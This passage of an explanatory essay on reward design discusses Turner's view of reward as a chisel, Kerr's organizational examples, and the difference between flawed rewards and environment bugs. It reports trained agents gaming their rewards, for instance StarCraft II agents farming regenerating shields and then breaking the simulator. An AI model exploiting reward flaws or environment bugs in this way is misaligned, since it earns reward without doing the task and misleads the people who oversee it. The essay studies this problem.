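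The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the idea that a reward has to describe what we want. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* responds to a two-step plan that the researcher Paul Christiano had described, which is to find an objective that captures what humans want and then build a system that adopts it. Turner thinks of reward as a chisel that shapes a system, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer can teach a dog to stand on its hind legs by first giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, deliberately rewarding A while hoping for B.

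If Turner is right, a difference between the reward and the goal doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake. We would also need to know what the reward teaches. But the rewards described above are still flawed. Training on game scores taught agents to stay near the top of the dungeon, whether or not they "wanted" a high score in any meaningful sense. The dog trainer also stops rewarding lifted paws once the dog can do better, while Kerr's organizations kept rewarding A year after year.

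Finally, some AI systems earn a high reward by exploiting a fault in their environment. *AI Alignment* (2023), another survey, treats simulator bugs as a separate source of failure from poor reward design. Dharna and colleagues make a similar division. Designers have to change a flawed reward, but when the environment allows behavior it shouldn't, the reward may be reasonable, and they have to fix the bug or enforce a rule they had taken for granted.

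The same research project can run into flaws in both the reward and the environment. Researchers rewarded teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging their enemies. Some enemies had shields that grew back, and because of a flaw in the reward, the agents earned more by letting these enemies recover and damaging them again than by destroying them. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a flaw in the environment that let them break the simulator.

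Kerr's article contains both kinds too, though he blamed the reward in every case. Students who rely on files of old exams are responding to the reward for grades, but a professor can stop them by writing a new exam, without changing what grades are worth. Dharna and colleagues admit the boundary is fuzzy. General Electric could have changed the reward by counting only turbines that worked at the customer's plant, or it could have kept the reward and forbidden managers to load unfinished turbines onto trains that weren't going anywhere.
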